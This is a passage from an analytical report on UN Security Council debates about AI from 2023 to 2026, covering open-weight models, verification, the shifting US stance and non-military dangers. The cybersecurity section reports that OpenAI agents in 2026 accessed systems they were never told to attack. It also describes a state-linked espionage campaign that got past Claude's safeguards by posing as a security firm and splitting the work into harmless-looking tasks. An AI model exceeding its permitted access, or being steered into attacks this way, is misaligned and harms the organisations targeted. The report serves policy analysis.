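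Bengio's forecast is for 2030 at the earliest. The trend behind it has continued, and progress in mathematics has been faster than expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of AI catastrophe, as saying that a week before the proof was announced, forecasters didn't expect one until 2035. Yudkowsky also argues that the same methods should work for anything a developer can definitely test. But much of what people do for a living, such as negotiating or managing staff, has no test as clear as a proof checker. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence of fast progress but weaker evidence that AI will soon surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

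### Did open models win?

Speakers at the Council usually said "open-source" when they meant open-weight. Anyone can download and adapt an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. LeCun's main example of a company committed to such models was Meta, which has since changed its policy several times.

| Date | Meta's model | Could anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|
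| From 2023 | Llama family | Yes, on Meta's terms |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | No |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer | Yes, under a permissive licence |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest | No |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Yes, with commercial limits |

In April, Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because few people could use it outside Meta's own products. In an August essay, Zuckerberg returned to LeCun's theme and warned against leaving control of superintelligence to a few companies, institutions or governments, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). But two months later, Meta kept Muse Wonder closed. Its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said Meta would keep releasing good open models but not its strongest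 one, according to IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026). Wang's reasons concerned security and performance, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes fast-growing demand for open models despite Meta's retreat, with Chinese companies leading the field. Lambert writes that without two American releases that October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have outranked the best Western one. Even Muse Spark Open, the strongest American open model at that point, was behind the leading Chinese models, which had come out in July and August. The most capable models overall were closed and came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and now Meta.

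Whether LeCun was wrong depends on what he meant by "dominate". Closed models are ahead in capability, but he may yet turn out to be right if he meant the number of people and companies building on a model. He gave no date, so nobody can show that the forecast has failed. His claim of inevitability looks much weaker, though, now that the company he praised for its openness has decided to keep its best work closed.

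His proposal for joint training has fared no better. The leading open models come from single companies, which set the terms of use. According to Lambert, products that use Meta's Muse Spark Open must display "Built with Muse", and any company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence. Users must also accept a policy on permitted uses, and the conditions extend to the model's outputs. Lambert notes that Meta had imposed the branding rule on Llama as well. A government that built a national assistant on such a model would be relying on Meta's permission rather than on the common resource that LeCun described to the Council.

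### Li and Choi on who gets to build AI

Li and Choi both came from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which Li co-directs. In their briefings, both focused more on who builds AI than on what AI might do by itself.

Li called for public investment in AI because training a modern system takes so much data and computing power that a few large corporations and countries do most of the innovating. She wanted governments to see AI as "a strategic asset to invest in" as well as something to regulate. Her model was an American pilot programme, the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers and government data. She also proposed a multilateral research institute, a network of centres that would pool resources across borders and set norms for responsible AI. The written text, Li (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Maintenance of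 International Peace and Security*, links to a white paper from her own institute that sets out the case for this proposal.

University researchers like Li would benefit directly from such spending. She also had a commercial interest, having co-founded World Labs, a spatial intelligence company, earlier that year. Neither the Council's record nor the list of posts in her text mentions the company, although her text states that she spoke in an individual capacity.

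Li wanted the institute's norms to be "rooted in democratic values", which might have made some of the governments present reluctant to support it. The most similar body the UN has since created is the Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the General Assembly in August 2025. It assesses research and has no mandate to run laboratories or share out computing power.

Her third theme was that research should come before policy. She said much remained unknown about the scale of risks such as biased algorithms, disinformation and the misuse of autonomous systems. Bengio agreed about the uncertainty but concluded that governments should prepare for bad outcomes before the evidence is complete. Li's approach works well for harms that build up gradually and leave data behind, but it is less useful against something that might happen only once.

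Choi (2025), in *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All*, questioned the need for so much computing power. She argued that the industry had put most of its effort into scaling, which means building ever larger systems on ever more data. She granted that the results were impressive but said that scaling shut most of the world out of research. She wanted governments to fund riskier work on systems that could learn from far less data and recognise what they do not know. She also asked for shared computers, open data in many languages, and fellowships.

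LeCun expected local developers to fine-tune a common model to suit their own values. Choi went further, telling the Council that today's models work less well in many languages and carry narrow cultural assumptions, and that patching them afterwards would not fix this. She wanted developers to rethink the training data, learning objectives and tests from the start.

There has been progress on one part of Choi's agenda. Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them, about 5 per cent, for each piece of text it processes, and Meta says it can run on two Apple desktop machines with about a terabyte of memory between them. Most schools and clinics in poor countries still can't afford that. These models are also only cheaper to run, whereas Choi's main concern was the cost of building them. A researcher in Freetown can now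 use a powerful model without a data centre but still can't train one. The advances of 2026 don't refute Choi, because she didn't predict that scaling would stop working. Her hope that a very different method might do as well with far fewer resources remains untested.

All four researchers warned the Council about concentrated power, and later events support this warning more clearly than any of their others. As remedies, LeCun proposed free models, Li proposed public investment, Choi proposed cheaper methods, and Bengio proposed government oversight of the companies. None of these has done much so far to increase the small number of leading firms.

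### Verification and red lines

Bengio told members that better safety research would not be enough, because countries that distrust one another will need to verify that others are keeping to any agreement. He compared this with nuclear arms control. He said researchers were developing software and hardware to do this, and referred members to a brief by the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Li was a member of that board when she addressed the Council.

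The comparison works best for training. Enriching uranium takes large plants and scarce material, and training a leading AI model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, so inspectors have something to look for in both cases. But a finished model is a file, and once a developer has published it, no inspector could find every copy, especially if it can run on a pair of desktop computers. An agreement might therefore limit what states and companies train, but it could do little about a model that is already public. Bengio's programme conflicts with LeCun's because verification can no longer cover a powerful model once a company releases it openly. No international agreement yet limits the training of large models, so the verification tools have had no real test.

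Earlier in the week of his briefing, Bengio had joined some 200 experts, former heads of state and Nobel laureates in calling on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines", limits that no developer or user of AI may cross. He did not tell the Council what those limits should be, and that choice largely determines whether anyone could enforce them. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is easy to write, but a government could break it inside a command system that other countries cannot inspect. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would be easier to check, but it would also restrict harmless models and miss small dangerous ones.

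## How did the American position change between the two meetings?

In July 2023 the United States accepted that the Security Council might one day act on AI. In December 2024 it asked the Council to help write international rules and eventually enforce them, and in September 2025 it rejected all international control of AI. The change of president in January 2025 explains most of the reversal. But the December 2024 request was vaguer than it sounded, and parts of the earlier policy survived under Donald Trump.

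### From DeLaurentis to Blinken

Jeffrey DeLaurentis, speaking for the United States in 2023, said AI was already helping people to grow food, predict storms and identify diseases (UN Security Council, *Maintenance of international peace and security*, 2023). He warned that it could also spread disinformation, amplify bias and inequality, and worsen cyberattacks and human rights abuses. He said no state should use it to "censor, constrain, repress or disempower people".

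The American measures DeLaurentis listed were voluntary or still at the planning stage. President Joe Biden had met the leading AI companies that May. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had published voluntary guidelines on managing AI risks. The United States had also proposed a political declaration on military AI that would keep a human chain of command accountable for such systems. DeLaurentis welcomed further Council discussion of "when and how to take action" against governments or other groups that misused AI, which left the Council a possible role but committed the United States to very little.

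Antony Blinken's speech of December 2024, printed in the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2024), also began with the benefits. Scientists were using AI to find drugs against resistant bacteria and crystal structures for better car batteries. He said it could speed up progress on nearly 80 per cent of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. He then warned that hackers could use AI to make their attacks more destructive and harder to trace, that repressive governments were using it to target journalists and dissidents, and that a malfunctioning algorithm in a weapon could start a conflict by accident.

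In much of the rest of his speech, Blinken listed agreements that the United States had made or promoted. The treaty in the table is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, though he did not name it.

| Agreement | Who joined | Content | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pledges | Leading American AI companies | Watermarks and similar tools to identify AI-generated content; better protection of models against hackers | Voluntary |
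| Group of Seven code of conduct | Seven large industrial democracies, for developers everywhere | Safety tests, research into harms, public reports on a system's limitations | Voluntary |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 | All UN members, by consensus | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI that respects human rights and supports development | Not binding |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | The United States and partner governments | Shared benchmarks for testing AI systems | Advisory |
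| Council of Europe treaty | The European Union, the United States and nine other countries | Protection of human rights, democracy and the rule of law when governments use AI | Binds only states that ratify it |
| Guidelines for military AI | Nearly 60 governments | Oversight by senior officials; respect for international humanitarian law | Voluntary |

Blinken also mentioned an understanding with China on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, and a group that the United States and Morocco had set up at the UN to share good practice. The United States had made diplomatic progress, since the military guidelines had been only an American proposal when DeLaurentis spoke. But none of the six items on Blinken's list gave governments a way to punish a violation, and only the treaty could bind anyone. The United States had signed that treaty but not ratified it.

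Blinken then went much further, saying that the Council had adapted to terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons and now had to use its collective power to help "set, update and eventually enforce international norms on AI". He did not say which norms he meant or how the Council would enforce them. Enforcement would presumably have meant sanctions or another binding measure, which the United States could veto. Blinken was also about to leave office, so he could make this proposal without having to carry it out.

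### The new administration

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 32 days after Blinken's meeting, and revoked Biden's main executive order on AI the same day. The order had required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests with the government. Three days later Trump signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of policy and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

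In February Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Around 60 countries, including China, endorsed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The White House published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan said that international bodies, including the UN and the Group of Seven, had too often backed burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. Seven months earlier, Blinken had presented a Group of Seven code as an American achievement. The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidelines on AI risk, which DeLaurentis had cited in 2023. It still called for the government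 to evaluate the most advanced models for risks to national security.

### Kratsios's speech

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, represented the United States on 24 September 2025. He spoke for less than five minutes, according to *Kratsios On AI*, an admiring commentary from the Lexington Institute.

According to the United Nations transcript, Kratsios began with the American aim of creating and protecting the most innovative AI industry in the world. He described the Action Plan's three pillars as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security. He said AI would help soldiers and statesmen make better decisions more quickly, but conceded that improper use could weaken deterrence, destabilise relations between states, and reinforce "political control and social engineering". He promised that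 American national security systems would meet American legal standards for privacy, civil liberties and transparency. He did not mention international humanitarian law, which Blinken had said military AI should follow.

Kratsios then said that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He argued that a flourishing future would come from free citizens, prudent statesmen and sovereign nations, not from "bureaucratic management". He described "ideological fixations on social equity, climate catastrophism and so-called existential risk" as dangers to progress. He thanked Bengio for his briefing but did not answer the warning about loss of control.

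In the last part of the speech, Kratsios offered to sell allies and trading partners "full-stack" packages of chips, models and software, so that they could build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American technology. He called on every Council member "to do the same", apparently meaning that they too should seek prosperity and security through deals. He did not ask the Council itself to do anything. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* noted the different tone and cited the United States as an example of a major power changing its view of the Council's role.

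### What stayed the same

All three speakers expected AI to do great good, and all three warned that governments could use it for repression. Blinken and Kratsios both treated American companies as the source of the world's best AI. Blinken said this gave the United States a responsibility to influence how AI developed everywhere, while Kratsios spoke first of a responsibility to "our fellow citizens".

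Kratsios's worry about regulation was not entirely new, since the American concept note of 2024 had warned against a "patchwork" of rules. Both administrations also wanted more countries to use American AI. Blinken described providing training and tools to developers abroad with the help of American companies, while Kratsios proposed exports. Foreign ministries might end up using the same products under either policy, though poor countries could more easily afford Blinken's.

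Kratsios attacked the concern that people might lose control of AI, which the earlier American speakers, DeLaurentis and Blinken, had never raised in the Council. Blinken came closest when he mentioned a malfunctioning weapon. Kratsios broke more sharply with them by leaving out the Sustainable Development Goals, the digital divide and shared international norms.

### Is global governance a threat?

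Besides his argument about innovation, Kratsios said that broad overregulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He did not explain how, but there are two plausible ways. Large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than small ones, so heavy rules may drive small developers out. Governments might also try to take control of an international body with real authority over AI, and many of those governments are authoritarian.

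But AI became concentrated in a few companies when there was hardly any international regulation, and Choi had blamed that concentration on the cost of scaling. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would spare small developers, so Kratsios's argument is stronger against badly designed rules than against rules in general. The risk of capture is harder to dismiss. It depends on how much power governments would give the body, and nobody at the meeting had proposed a detailed design.

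His second argument was about sovereignty. The Lexington Institute praised him for making clear that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that the UN's new mechanisms were "not top-down power grabs" and that regulation would stay with sovereign states, according to *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. This is accurate for the two bodies the General Assembly had just created, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue (an annual meeting on AI governance), because neither can give orders to a government or a company.

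Kratsios, however, was objecting to something that some UN leaders and members did hope to build. António Guterres had opened the debate by asking for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" covering AI systems from design to decommissioning, and Panama's foreign minister had also called for an international regulatory framework. Gill was describing what the UN had already set up, not these proposals.

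Sovereignty can also be an argument for cooperation. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent built by OpenAI had accessed a government database of health statistics, the Center on International Cooperation reports. Being free to write its own AI laws did little to protect Australia from a system developed in another country. A government in that position needs some influence over American developers, and an international agreement is one of the few ways to get it unless the US government offers it directly.

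The argument that international bodies move too slowly has better evidence. UN members agreed in September 2024 to set up the Scientific Panel, created it eleven months later and appointed its members only in February 2026. AI changed a great deal in those 17 months. Once the panel existed, though, it worked quickly, publishing a brief on the break-in at Hugging Face about two months after the event. International bodies may be too slow to write detailed technical rules but fast enough to investigate accidents.

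China and Spain also defended the UN's role. According to the United Nations transcript, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, attacked "unilateralism and protectionism" immediately before Kratsios spoke. The report that quotes Gill places Ma immediately after Kratsios, which makes Ma's attack sound like a reply. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, strongly supported international cooperation the day after Kratsios spoke.

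### From the debate to December 2026

American votes at the UN soon matched the speech. In late 2025 the United States voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting the previous year's. The Assembly had created the Scientific Panel without a vote, so the United States had not had to go on record against it. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. More than 70 countries abstained or did not vote.

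Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance at an AI summit in New Delhi the week after the vote on the panel. AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports him saying that the administration had already stated this position many times. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington and urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he contrasted this with "digital sovereignty", the belief that a country should build and control its whole technology supply chain. American officials thus invoked sovereignty to resist the UN, but discouraged other countries from invoking it to do without foreign suppliers, many of which are American.

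Trump made the argument himself at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, which he wanted to rename "super intelligence". He said it was bigger than the industrial revolution and that he would not stifle it. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he added that the Department of Justice would watch the technology closely. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, quotes him as saying that the people now warning that AI would kill everyone were the "very same people" who had predicted that global warming would.

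This is a poor answer to the people who briefed the Council the next day. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone and that governments would have to cooperate internationally, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Neither man is known for climate forecasts, and both run companies that Washington wants to succeed. Self-interest wouldn't show that the danger is imaginary, though a sceptic could say that international rules would suit companies already in the lead, which is close to Kratsios's point about centralisation.

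Kratsios spoke for the United States at that meeting too. He said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reports. He saw no grounds for pausing development or for constraining it through new global structures, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. He objected to where dialogue might lead, which left some room for talks. The United States had reached a narrow agreement with China on AI incidents, which the Center lists among that week's main developments. Washington evidently accepts some international cooperation on AI safety when it can choose its partner and the terms.

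*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) argued that the administration and its allies were alone in wanting faster development without ground rules from governments. Domestic policy then began to change. On 29 September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance presented both as a way to work with companies instead of regulating them. A new "Super Intelligence Force" first met in October. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026) described its task as reining in AI without losing the American lead. Blinken's list had also started with an accord with companies, so on this point Trump's government had moved some way back towards Biden's position.

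The American position on international institutions has not changed in a similar way. The United States hosts the Group of Twenty (G20) summit in Miami in December 2026, and a White House official said beforehand that it would press the other members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*).

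## What dangers outside the battlefield did states name?

Outside the battlefield, states warned the Council most often about disinformation and cyberattacks. Fewer mentioned terrorists, chemical and biological weapons, or AI that people can no longer control. Speakers had raised all of these dangers at the first meeting, in July 2023, and later meetings added examples but no new categories. Many of the examples were weak because the speaker described a real problem without showing that AI had caused it. Even so, AI-assisted cyberattacks have since gone further than any member described, though there is much less evidence that AI-made propaganda reaches large audiences.

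The table gives a rough count of the Council members that linked AI to each danger.

| Danger | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation or deepfakes | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Cyberattacks | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Terrorists and other non-state groups, or weapons of mass destruction | 10 | 5 | 8 |

The low figure for terrorists and weapons in 2024 may reflect the questions the United States asked, which were mostly about governance. In 2025, Korea asked directly about the most urgent risks of misuse. The table omits loss of control because many speakers did not clearly separate human control of weapons from control of AI in general, so any count would be arbitrary.

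### Disinformation and deepfakes

France spoke most specifically about disinformation in 2023. According to the UN Security Council record, its ambassador, Nicolas de Rivière, said generative AI made it cheap to mass-produce false content and tailor each message to its recipient. He cited disinformation campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic and those accompanying Russia's war against Ukraine, but he didn't say that AI had produced any of them. Albania's ambassador spoke of deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos) and of unnamed countries that interfered in other people's democracies.

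Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said algorithms on Western social networks were learning to spread fakes and to block "truths that hurt". He also complained that Meta let users call for the killing of Russians, but this had little to do with AI, because Meta's managers decide what its users may post.

According to the UN Security Council record, France said in December 2024 that people were already using generative AI in campaigns to destabilise societies and states. Sierra Leone's ambassador said African countries whose digital infrastructure was still developing were increasingly vulnerable to such campaigns, which could damage fragile societies and democratic processes. Korea's ambassador, Joonkook Hwang, called AI a potentially "unstoppable" spreader of disinformation but said AI could also guard against disinformation.

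Malta spoke at all three meetings, the last time from outside the Council, and its warnings about disinformation became more specific. In 2023 it said that malicious actors could use AI for disinformation. In 2024 it asked for safeguards so that AI would not undermine "information integrity". In 2025, according to the United Nations transcript, its representative said that social media was awash with "AI slop", mostly AI-generated videos that exploit recommendation algorithms, and that bots with free access to the platforms could spread falsehoods cheaply around the world. Malta's remedy was to teach people digital literacy.

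Other speakers in 2025 named more specific targets. Denmark and France said that AI-assisted disinformation undermined UN peacekeepers, and Somalia's president warned of interference in fragile peace processes, according to the UN transcript of the first sitting. The Secretary-General also named humanitarian access and elections as targets.

Some governments outside the Council described attacks on their own countries. Yemen's vice-president, Aidarous al-Zubaidi, said the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement his government is fighting, used AI to spread misinformation and propaganda. He gave no example, and the war gave him an obvious reason to accuse them. Bangladesh's envoy, Lutfey Siddiqui, said people outside the country were using "weaponized AI" to target it with disinformation, but did not say who they were. He argued that false stories spread especially fast in Bangladesh because it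 is so densely populated. Online rumours can spread without high population density, but density could well make their consequences worse, because a crowd can gather quickly where many people live close together.

Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia widely used AI for propaganda and to weaken trust in democratic institutions, according to the United Nations transcript of the second sitting. Russia's position had shifted by 2025. In 2023 Polyanskiy read out a chatbot's answer that listed disinformation among the dangers, then called the general link between AI and threats to peace "somewhat artificial". In 2025 Russia's representative himself said that fake content could influence public opinion and elections.

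### Does AI-made propaganda reach many people?

In December 2024, LeCun called predictions of a flood of AI-generated disinformation overblown, but gave no figures. No member answered him, although ten raised disinformation at the same meeting.

Earlier that month Meta, LeCun's employer, had published figures on misinformation during that year's major elections, including those in Bangladesh, India and the United States. AI-generated content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 per cent of all the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms. Meta benefits from a low number, and fact-checkers see only a small share of posts and can't reliably recognise text written by a chatbot. Even so, a flood of deepfakes should have produced a higher figure.

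OpenAI reported similar evidence in June 2025. It described several covert influence operations that had used its models, some of them probably run from China, Russia or Iran. It had stopped most of them early, and they had not reached large audiences of real people. The operators could write posts and comments faster with AI, but they still had to find readers. OpenAI can only see operations that use its own models, so it may have missed more successful ones.

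Conversations with AI can shift people's political opinions, according to experiments published in December 2025 by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with chatbots, and the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, however, while someone running a propaganda campaign has to persuade people to start talking.

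LeCun was therefore right about reach on the evidence available when he spoke, and figures from mid-2025 also supported him. He was less justified in treating the matter as settled, because his argument was about volume. A single convincing deepfake at a bad moment could set off the diplomatic crisis the Secretary-General warned of, and an average across millions of posts doesn't measure that risk. Yemen and Bangladesh may also have suffered real harm, but neither gave the Council enough detail to check.

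### Cyberattacks

The first warnings about cyberattacks were general. France said in 2023 that AI would allow more sophisticated attacks and that attackers could also target AI systems. Albania mentioned new cyberweapons, and Gabon said that hacker networks had stepped up their attacks. The Secretary-General went further, telling the Council that AI-enabled attacks were already hitting critical infrastructure and the UN's peacekeeping and humanitarian operations.

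France said in 2024 that AI helped attackers find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. South Korea's Hwang warned that AI could worsen cyberattacks and the spread of weapons of mass destruction "when used by irresponsible actors such as North Korea", which was stealing cryptocurrency to pay for its weapons programmes. He did not say that the thieves had used AI, so the thefts were evidence of North Korea's motive and skill but not of AI's role.

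Some evidence of that role emerged eight months later, in a different scheme. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that North Korean operatives had used its model, Claude, to get and keep remote jobs at large American technology companies. They used it to prepare for interviews and then to do the work, and their wages helped fund the regime. Hwang had identified North Korea as a plausible user of AI, but its best-documented use was job fraud rather than theft from cryptocurrency exchanges.

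In the September 2025 debate, Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, said that hostile countries, mainly Russia, attacked Poland every day, and that the country had recorded more than 100,000 confirmed incidents in the previous year. That figure appears to cover cyber incidents of every kind, and ordinary phishing and fraud usually make up most of such national counts. It isn't a measure of AI attacks, because Nawrocki didn't attribute the incidents to AI. He mentioned AI next as a possible "shield" against them.

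Guyana and El Salvador worried about attacks on critical infrastructure, and El Salvador added global supply chains. Liechtenstein, which the transcript labels as Lithuania, said that states broadly agreed that international law applied in cyberspace but did not agree on how to hold anyone accountable for atrocities committed by cyber means. Algeria, which had chaired the negotiations on the UN's convention against cybercrime, proposed the convention as a legal basis for protecting states' data.

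None of the fifteen members described an actual attack carried out with AI, although Anthropic had reported one a month earlier. In the same August report, it said that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health services, emergency services and government bodies. The tool let one person do work that had once needed a team. It helped to break into networks, choose which data to take and draft the ransom demands, some of which exceeded $500,000.

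In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a more serious case, an espionage campaign that it attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm, and split the operation into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. They tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Anthropic made the case public in November, too late for delegates to discuss it in the September debate.

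These cases support most of what states had said and go beyond it. Blinken had told the Council that AI would make attacks more destructive and harder to trace. His point about tracing is less certain, because the attackers used a commercial service and Anthropic could watch them. Attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers would leave the developer no such record. China's diplomats had themselves warned of "hacker attacks" in 2024 and of criminal networks in 2025.

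In the 2026 incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia, OpenAI's agents got into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. States at the Council had instead imagined a hostile government or criminal behind every AI cyberattack. Most of their remedies, such as sharing information about attackers or prosecuting them, depend on having someone to identify and punish.

### Terrorists and weapons of mass destruction

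The members that raised terrorism in 2023 mostly talked about recruitment, propaganda and drones. Mozambique listed terrorist recruitment among many possible abuses, along with scams and cheating by students. Ghana said terrorist groups in Africa might be experimenting with drones. Japan had just hosted a UN event on terrorists' misuse of AI.

The United Kingdom warned that AI could help states and other groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, and Albania mentioned advanced biological weapons. Brazil's ambassador was the most specific, citing reports that AI-assisted computers could develop new poisonous compounds within hours and design new pathogens. The report about poisons almost certainly came from an experiment published in 2022, in which researchers at a drug-discovery company used their software to design toxic molecules instead of drugs. In less than six hours it proposed about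 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them. A terrorist would still have to obtain the ingredients, produce the poison and disperse it, which are much harder to do with software.

Few states mentioned terrorism, crime or weapons of mass destruction at the December 2024 meeting. Ecuador said that terrorists and criminals could use AI for recruitment, coordination and incitement, and Slovenia mentioned terrorist propaganda. Only South Korea said that AI might help weapons of mass destruction spread.

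In 2025 Panama's foreign minister, Javier Martínez-Acha, gave the fullest account of extremist recruitment. He said that extremist groups were already using AI to radicalise and recruit people and to raise money, and that they had exploited digital platforms and video games to find vulnerable people and automatically send them hate propaganda. He was more precise than members had been on the subject in 2023, because he described how and where it happened. But he named no group or incident, and automated targeting on social media predates generative AI, so it's unclear how much of the problem was new.

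David Lammy, speaking for the United Kingdom, warned of "ultra novel chemical and biological weapons" within easy reach of malign actors because, he said, everyone from diplomats to terrorists now carried superhuman expertise in a smartphone. AI companies shared part of his concern. In May 2025 Anthropic had applied stricter safeguards to a new model as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. Lammy exaggerated what a phone can supply, since much of the skill of growing a pathogen or handling a nerve agent comes from practice in a laboratory. Still, his warning differed in substance from Britain's in 2023, because by 2025 the developers themselves no longer felt able to dismiss the danger.

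China asked the Council to pay attention to the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal networks, and to promote a joint response. It had also raised terrorist misuse in 2023, making this one of the steadier parts of its position. Israel, which Malaysia had just accused of using AI against civilians in Gaza, said it could be catastrophic if such technology spread to terrorist groups.

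Interpol gave the Council the best evidence on crime. It said criminals were using AI-generated content for impersonation scams and online sexual blackmail, often as part of larger businesses that also traffic people. It had warned its members about deepfake fraud. In 2024 it also led an operation, supported by Korea, that took down thousands of online scams across five continents, though it did not say how many had used AI. Such fraud rarely threatens peace between states, but it is a much more common use of AI than terrorism.

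Morocco suggested that the Council might copy its resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, which requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. That resolution works largely through controls on materials and equipment, which customs officers can stop at a border. Such controls are harder to apply to AI. Ukraine's foreign minister said that weapons of mass destruction are hard to acquire and move, while AI has no physical borders. A similar resolution could still require states to screen orders for dangerous chemicals or synthetic DNA, but it would do less to stop someone copying an AI model.

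### Loss of control

Members discussed loss of control in some detail in 2023. Yi Zeng, one of that year's briefers, told them that present and future AI carried a risk of human extinction because people had found no way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. He added that nobody had given a superintelligence, an AI more capable than any human, a practical reason to protect humankind, and that finding a solution might take decades.

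Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Manuel Gonçalves, said that AI was advancing so fast that it might "no longer be safely controllable". He said some models already had abilities that their creators could neither understand nor control, and cited the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who brings a broom to life and can't make it stop. He wanted governments to negotiate a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence emerged that it posed an existential risk, but he did not say what evidence would be enough. Waiting for proof of such a risk is dangerous, because the clearest proof might be a system that people had already failed to stop.

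China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that AI must not run away from people "like a wild horse" and that humankind must be able to press a pause button at critical moments. Ecuador's ambassador raised the problem of alignment and compared it with the questions that faced Einstein and Oppenheimer. Albania attributed fears for civilisation to people who were "more alarmist". The United Kingdom had called the meeting and was preparing a summit on AI safety, but neither it nor the United States raised the possibility of losing control.

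Mozambique and Ecuador spoke again in 2024, this time through their foreign ministers, but neither returned to the idea. Mozambique now wanted binding rules on AI in armed conflict, and Ecuador wanted them for autonomous weapons. Korea took up the subject instead. Hwang said that AI itself would be a future threat, as well as the people who abused it, because it might end up "out of human control". He described AI as an unpredictable threat whose knowledge could be unlimited, and cited Henry Kissinger's last book on the possibility of AI upsetting the whole international system. He called for cooperation across borders but gave no details.

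At the same meeting, Slovenia quoted the Secretary-General in calling AI an "existential threat", though he had also called it the greatest opportunity. Slovenia's representative then discussed cyber operations, disinformation and autonomous weapons, but did not say how AI might end human existence.

By September 2025 the vocabulary was more common, but speakers used it for different things. In its press summary of the first sitting, the United Nations attributed the existential threat to the misuse or weaponisation of AI. That differs from loss of control, which requires no bad intentions. President Lee of Korea mixed the two when he said that AI escaping human control would lead to disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks, which people mostly do on purpose.

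Lammy told members that superintelligence was "on the horizon", a much stronger forecast than anything Britain had said to the Council before. But he described it as acting "on our behalf". He recommended resilience, by which he meant learning to use the tools and building them safely into society. That is sensible advice for a technology that does what people ask, but it's hard to see what resilience would consist of if a system far more capable than its users stopped obeying them.

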